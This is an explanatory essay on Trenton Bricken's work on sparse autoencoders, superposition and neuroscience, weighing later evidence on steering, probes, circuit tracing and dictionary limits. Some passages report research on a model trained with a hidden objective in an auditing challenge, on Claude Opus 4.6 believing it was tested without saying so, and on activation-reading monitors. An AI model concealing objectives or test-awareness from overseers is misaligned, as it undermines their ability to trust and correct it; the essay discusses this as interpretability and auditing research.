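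Bricken's account holds up best when features are forced on. The Arabic feature passed this test in 2023, and when Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. It is less clear whether dictionaries are a good way to steer a model. Wu, Arora and colleagues found in *AxBench* (2025) that sparse autoencoders were not competitive with other methods and that prompting worked best. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that the features that respond to a concept are often not the ones that produce it. When they chose features by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and came close to supervised methods. So features do have causal effects, as Bricken said they should, but a label based on what activates a feature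 can be a poor guide to what the feature does.

It is harder to dismiss the worry that an autoencoder may only be finding clusters in the text, which would reveal nothing about what the model has learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a version of the model with shuffled weights. Many of its features fired on single tokens, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. But when Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on larger models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, the standard automated interpretability scores were about as high for random networks as for trained ones.

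This is a serious problem for the scores. A feature that fires on one word is easy to describe, so it can score as well as one that tracks an abstract idea, and a high average does not show that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned. It is a smaller problem for features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The autoencoder has no access to what the rest of the network does with the activations, so clustering alone would not explain why forcing a feature on produces the behaviour expected from its label.

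The most damaging results concern prediction. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than detectors that used dictionary features, especially on types of prompt absent from the training examples. One might expect the opposite if the dictionary had found the model's real units. The team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders. By the end of the year, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a wider retreat from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which they could measure progress directly.

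Dictionaries also leave out a good deal. Bricken and colleagues reported that their main one preserved 79% of what the layer contributed to the model's predictions, compared with deleting the layer. Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that such percentages make the method look better than it is. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who has also worked on sparse autoencoders, basically agreed and called the usual baseline "really quite wonky". He added that a dictionary should also be judged on how well people can explain its features. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the conversion into computing power is difficult, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful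 despite their errors. Templeton and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous way to tell whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reasonably reply to the DeepMind result that harmful intent is a known target with labelled examples, so a probe should do better there. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the difference between these two tasks explains most of the conflicting evidence. Bricken made a similar case to Patel. But this argument gives up part of the original promise, because someone who understood a model's true components should be able to use them for known problems too.

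Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects could steer models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but they required no dictionary. If Cammarata is right that researchers can study a network without first untangling it, the main reason for training a dictionary disappears.

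Bricken's doubt about manifolds turned out to be well founded. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line contains. The dictionary had separate features for overlapping ranges of the count, but their directions lay along a single smooth curve, and the researchers could explain the calculation more simply by using the curve. Each feature did correspond to a stretch of the line, but together they were discrete labels for a continuous quantity. Although this is only one task and other concepts may not be continuous, Bricken's claim that features are "discrete units" is too strong as a general rule.

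### From dictionaries to descriptions

When Bricken returned to Patel's podcast in 2025, he could point to uses beyond listing features, such as circuit tracing, which follows how features activate one another on the way to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic team used a tool related to the sparse autoencoder to show that, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas before it produced "Austin". The team said circuit tracing gave them a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

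The other was auditing. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, including Bricken, trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the exercise shows that dictionaries can contribute to an audit, but not that they were necessary.

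Anthropic has since developed a different way to read activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) still compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of the language model describes the activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Like Bricken's method, it needs no labels in advance, and nobody has to work out afterwards what each feature means. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions.

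In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks by breaking them into interpretable components, the programme that included *Towards Monosemanticity*. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining networks had proved difficult, and practical tools had become more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that some of Anthropic's production monitors now rely on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

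## What does he take from neuroscience, and what did wider audiences take from him?

The sparse autoencoder comes from a theory of how the brain sees. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, respond to a short edge at a particular place and angle. To explain this, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (1996) that V1 represents each scene with only a few active neurons.

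Their model treats a small patch of a photograph as a sum of patterns:

patch ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a pattern the size of the patch, and each a is its strength. Training looks for patterns and strengths that reduce

E = ‖patch − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity. S can be the absolute value of the strength, which gives the formula the same form as the sparse autoencoder's loss, with the patch in place of the activation vector and the patterns in place of the feature directions. The two methods differ mainly in how they find the strengths. Olshausen and Field repeatedly adjusted the strengths for each patch to find the best ones, while a sparse autoencoder estimates them in a single step.

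A simple example shows why this favours edges. Suppose a patch of 8 by 8 pixels is dark (0) on the left half and bright (1) on the right. A dictionary with one pattern per pixel needs 32 patterns at strength 1, for a penalty of 32. A single pattern that is bright on the right, scaled to length 1, rebuilds the same patch at strength √32, for a penalty of about 5.7. The lengths have to be fixed because training could otherwise lower the penalty by enlarging the patterns and shrinking the strengths. Olshausen and Field did not build edges into their model, but most of the patterns it learned were short edges much like those that V1 neurons respond to most strongly.

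Olshausen's group later applied dictionary learning to language. Bricken told Patel that Olshausen had a paper "back in 2018, 2019" on BERT, an early language model from Google. In it, early layers had a feature for the word "park", and later layers had separate features for the surname and the grassy area. The date is slightly off, since Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, date the sparse coding of BERT to Yun and colleagues in 2021. Bricken may have been thinking of a 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues, also from Olshausen's group, which Bricken's thesis lists among earlier studies of word embeddings.

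### Where the sparse code is

Olshausen and Field's model and Bricken's account of language models share a formula, but neurons play different roles in it. In Olshausen and Field's model, each neuron stands for one pattern, and its activity is the strength a. This activity is sparse, and a researcher can read the neurons one at a time. In Bricken's account, the neurons' activations take the place of the pixels, and the sparse code is a list of feature strengths that no neuron outputs. A single neuron therefore reveals little about the text, just as a single pixel reveals little about a photograph.

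The conclusion of Bricken's thesis lists interpretability among the benefits of sparsity, on the grounds that individual elements correspond to meaningful concepts. This is true of V1's edge detectors and many dictionary features, but not of sparse neurons in general. When his team trained models that allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic.

### Sparsity from noise

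Bricken cites an estimate that about 15% of the brain's neurons fire at any given time. The usual explanation for this sparse activity is that firing uses energy. In a 2023 study that became the third chapter of his thesis, Bricken, Olshausen and two colleagues tested another explanation, that sparse activity protects a network against noise. They removed the penalty on activity and added random noise to the inputs instead.

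Their main network had a single hidden layer of 10,000 neurons. It received noisy versions of 50,000 small colour photographs, or of 256-number summaries of them, and had to reconstruct the clean originals. As the team raised the noise, fewer neurons responded to each input. With photographs as input, some neurons came to resemble V1's edge detectors once the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.3 (a figure caption gives 0.1). Others resembled cells in the retina that respond to a spot and its surroundings in opposite ways.

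This happens because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose noise disturbs a neuron's input with standard deviation s. A neuron far above zero passes on all of that noise, so its average squared error is s². The error is half that for a neuron at exactly zero, and only about 0.6% of it for one 2s below zero. A neuron therefore adds the least error by staying well below zero most of the time. When it does fire, it should fire strongly, so that noise can't switch it off. It also helps if neurons specialise in different things, because errors in similar neurons reinforce one another.

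The effect could persist after the noise was gone. In a small three-layer language model, the share of active neurons in each layer was 17%, 18% and 30% without noise. When the team trained the model with strong noise and then removed it, the shares were 6%, 2% and 13%, with no significant loss of performance.

Bricken concludes that handling noise may be the main reason for sparse coding in the brain, with saved energy as a bonus. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that noise can be enough to produce sparse coding in some artificial networks. Networks with symmetric activation functions did not become sparse. The image classifier AlexNet lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on new images, and its apparent sparsity came from neurons that never fired. The team also judged by eye how closely the artificial neurons resembled biological cells. Karklin and Simoncelli had already obtained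 both kinds of cell in 2011 by combining noise with a penalty on activity, so the new result was that the penalty is unnecessary.

### A memory model that resembles attention

Bricken's first paper in the field, written with Cengiz Pehlevan in 2021, compares the brain with a different part of a language model: attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens. Attention compares a query with a key for each of those tokens, then averages the tokens' contents, giving exponentially more weight to closer matches.

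Pentti Kanerva published his model of sparse distributed memory in 1988 to explain how a brain might retrieve a memory from a partial or noisy cue. Each neuron has a fixed address, a string of ones and zeros. To store a pattern, the memory adds it to every neuron whose address differs from the pattern's in at most d places. To retrieve it, the memory adds up the contents of every neuron within d places of the query and takes a majority vote on each digit. Each stored pattern therefore influences the result in proportion to the number of neurons within d places of both the pattern and the query.

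With addresses of ten digits and d = 3, one can count the possible addresses that qualify:

| Digits in which query and pattern differ | Addresses close to both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 176 |
| 2 | 92 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 6 | 20 |
| 8 | 0 |

The count roughly halves at each of the first steps, which is close to exponential decay, and then falls to zero. Bricken shows that the same happens at the sizes used in real models, so the memory weights its patterns much as attention weights its tokens. The match requires vectors of equal length and a suitable setting for how sharply the weights fall off. In translation models with equal-length vectors, the settings learned in training were in a range that would also suit Kanerva's memory.

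Bricken links the memory model to the brain through the cerebellum, which by his figures holds 70–80% of the brain's neurons. In Kanerva's mapping, the cerebellum's tiny granule cells are the neurons with addresses. Their long fibres connect to Purkinje cells, which add up the signals as votes. These connections store the patterns, which climbing fibres supply. Bricken told Patel that the convergence of the memory model, the cerebellum and attention was "pretty striking".

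Bricken's comparison of attention to the cerebellum relies on two approximate resemblances, one between attention and Kanerva's memory model and the other between that model and the cerebellum. He lists gaps in the second. The model does not fully explain what the incoming fibres carry or how their signals arrive at the right moment, and it can't account for Purkinje cells that store time intervals. He also told Patel that the circuit is in "basically every organism", which goes too far. In his thesis, he more cautiously says it is in most organisms, including fruit flies.

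### Adding and binding

Kanerva's neurons hold several memories added together. Vector symbolic architectures, a family of methods from computational neuroscience, use such addition to compute. Bricken described two operations to Patel. Adding vectors puts them "in superposition", and binding links two vectors so that either can be used to retrieve the other. For strings of ones and zeros, binding means writing 1 wherever the two strings differ and 0 wherever they match. Binding 1011 to 0110 gives 1101, and binding 1101 to 1011 gives back 0110. Bricken compared binding to the keys and values in attention, and said that the two operations are enough to perform any computation. In practice, such a system also needs a memory to clean up noisy results and something to control the order of the steps.

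Addition works because long random vectors barely overlap. If someone adds ten random vectors, each made of 10,000 entries of +1 or −1, and then checks for one of the ten, the reading is 1 with a typical error of about 0.03. The error comes from the same interference as in the toy models, but here it is small enough to ignore. The designer of such a system chooses the vectors and keeps a list of them, whereas a language model learns its directions during training. Bricken needed dictionary learning because nobody has a list of those learned directions.

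Klindt and colleagues use "superposition" in an older and broader sense, which they trace to Paul Smolensky, who in 1990 defined it as representing a combination by the sum of its parts. They illustrate it with an image network's representations of an elephant and a pink ball, whose sum is close to the network's representation of a picture showing both. This example shows that the network adds its representations, but not that it has more features than dimensions.

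### Does the brain use superposition?

Bricken thinks the brain also uses superposition. He told Patel that it has to model the same sparse world as a language model, so it should also be short of room. He added that Olshausen thinks the brain regions "you don't hear about" do a great deal of computation in superposition. People talk about V1 because its edge detectors make sense. Bricken thinks they talk less about V2, the next visual area, because researchers haven't been able to make sense of it.

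The argument requires both a sparse world and a brain with fewer neurons than things worth representing. Some brain areas seem to have plenty of neurons. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, while V1 has more than a hundred million neurons, so V1 has room to spread the signal out into a sparse code. The number of things worth representing could still be larger. Klindt and colleagues think the world most likely has more hidden variables than the visual cortex has neurons, but this is an assumption, because nobody can count the variables.

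The argument from V2 is weaker, since researchers may fail to understand a neuron because they tested it with the wrong images. Freeman, Ziemba and colleagues found in *A functional and perceptual signature of the second visual area in primates* (2013) that V2 neurons respond more strongly to images with the statistical structure of natural textures than to noise matched for simpler properties. V1 neurons barely distinguish the two. V2 is still less well understood than V1, but researchers have explained part of what it does by testing single neurons with better-chosen images.

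Neuroscientists find neurons that look polysemantic and call this mixed selectivity. The best-known study is *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), by Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, who analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. Many neurons responded to combinations, such as a particular picture in a particular kind of task. Lack of room can't explain the mixing within that task, because it involved only a few variables and the researchers had recorded hundreds of neurons. They argued that mixing spreads a few variables over many dimensions, which lets later neurons pick out any combination with a simple weighted sum. Superposition does the reverse and squeezes many features into few dimensions.

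The same problem affects Bricken's remark that neuroscientists have long discussed superposition under the name "population coding". That term covers any code that spreads information over many neurons. In a textbook example, many neurons in the motor cortex jointly represent the direction of an arm movement, which can be described with only two or three numbers.

Some evidence supports his view. In an earlier study of image networks and of neural responses to images, Klindt and colleagues found that weighted combinations of neurons were on average easier to interpret than single neurons. Superposition would produce this result, but so would a code with no more features than neurons, if the features' directions didn't line up with individual neurons. A stronger test would need to recover more features than neurons and show that those features affect behaviour.

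Making features easier to interpret does not necessarily make them better at predicting brain activity. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues replaced ordinary word vectors with sparse ones. Accuracy on a test of interpretability rose from 46% to 92%, but the sparse vectors predicted brain scans only about as well as the ordinary ones.

The stronger test is hard to run on a brain. Bricken's team could record every neuron in a layer and force any feature on, but no neuroscientist has comparable access. He made this access part of his pitch to computational neuroscientists, telling Patel that a language model is an "alien brain" in which they can inspect and remove anything. In his thesis, he says sparse autoencoders will likely work on brain data and mentions new collaborations, but he reports no results. It is therefore still a conjecture that the brain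 uses superposition in his sense.

### "Alignment is solved"

Public reaction to the 2023 paper greatly overstated its results. Patel opened the 2024 episode by joking that Bricken was widely reported to have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He later explained that people on Twitter had responded to the paper with comments such as "alignment is solved guys". Bricken went along with the joke but rejected the claim. He said he lost sleep over how quickly models were improving and how poorly anyone understood them. When Patel asked what would let him approve a far more capable future model, Bricken said interpretability would first need to make a lot more progress.

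The paper gave little support for the slogan, because it made a tiny model easier to read, which is not the same as controlling it. Bricken and his co-authors also warned that even if sparse autoencoders fully solved superposition, researchers would still have to turn millions of small findings into an understanding of the whole model.

The blogger Scott Alexander published a more careful popular account, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023), four months before Bricken's first episode with Patel. He explained superposition as a small network simulating a larger one in which each neuron has one meaning, an image that comes from Anthropic's papers. The image conveys that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. But it can also suggest that the small network can do everything the large one could, which Adler and Shavit's limits on computation rule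 out.

Patel is the best-documented example of someone who learned directly from Bricken. At the end of the 2024 episode, he said that he had learned most of what he knew about AI from talking to Bricken and Douglas. Earlier, he had tried to restate the idea himself, describing a stream of information whose features are "infinitely, or at least to a large extent, splittable", in AI models and presumably in brains. He had understood that features belong to a shared space and that coarse ones divide into finer ones. He left out the requirement that features be rare, and Bricken's warning a few minutes earlier that at some point a larger dictionary may only be fitting noise. He also presumed that the description applied to brains, which had only been a conjecture.

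Researchers seem to have relied more on the papers. Klindt and colleagues place the 2023 and 2024 papers in a line of work that goes back to 1989 and describe a surge of publications on sparse autoencoders. ARENA, a training course in AI safety, has students rebuild the toy models and train their own autoencoders. In 2024, Bricken credited interpretability's popularity to Neel Nanda's efforts to promote it, and to Chris Olah's before that. Bricken has little public presence among neuroscientists, and his short profile on *The Transmitter*, a neuroscience news site, lists no articles.

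### Pictures for people outside the field

Some of Bricken's vivid analogies for newcomers are misleading. In his thesis, he compares superposition to a stack of transparent sheets, each printed with a different picture, and the sparse autoencoder to a tool that pulls the sheets apart. The comparison conveys that the pictures add together, but his stack contains all the sheets at once, and nobody could separate a thousand pictures that way. Sparse autoencoders work because each stack contains only a few sheets from a very large collection.

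In 2025 Patel asked whether explaining a model's deception through its features was like explaining the outcome of the Second World War through particle physics, and why researchers shouldn't just train a linear probe for dishonesty. Bricken replied that safety researchers should use every method. He compared questioning a model to a therapist asking a patient about troubling thoughts, and a linear probe to a polygraph, which gives only a crude summary. He compared interpretability researchers to neurosurgeons who look inside for parts that are active in troubling or unusual ways.

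The comparison explains well why asking a model about its intentions might not be enough, but it is less fair to probes. A polygraph measures sweat and pulse and has a poor reputation, whereas a probe can read the same activations as a sparse autoencoder. Probes had already outperformed sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's tests. A neurosurgeon also has a good map of the brain, while Bricken's team had to draw its own map of the model and could not be sure how much was missing.
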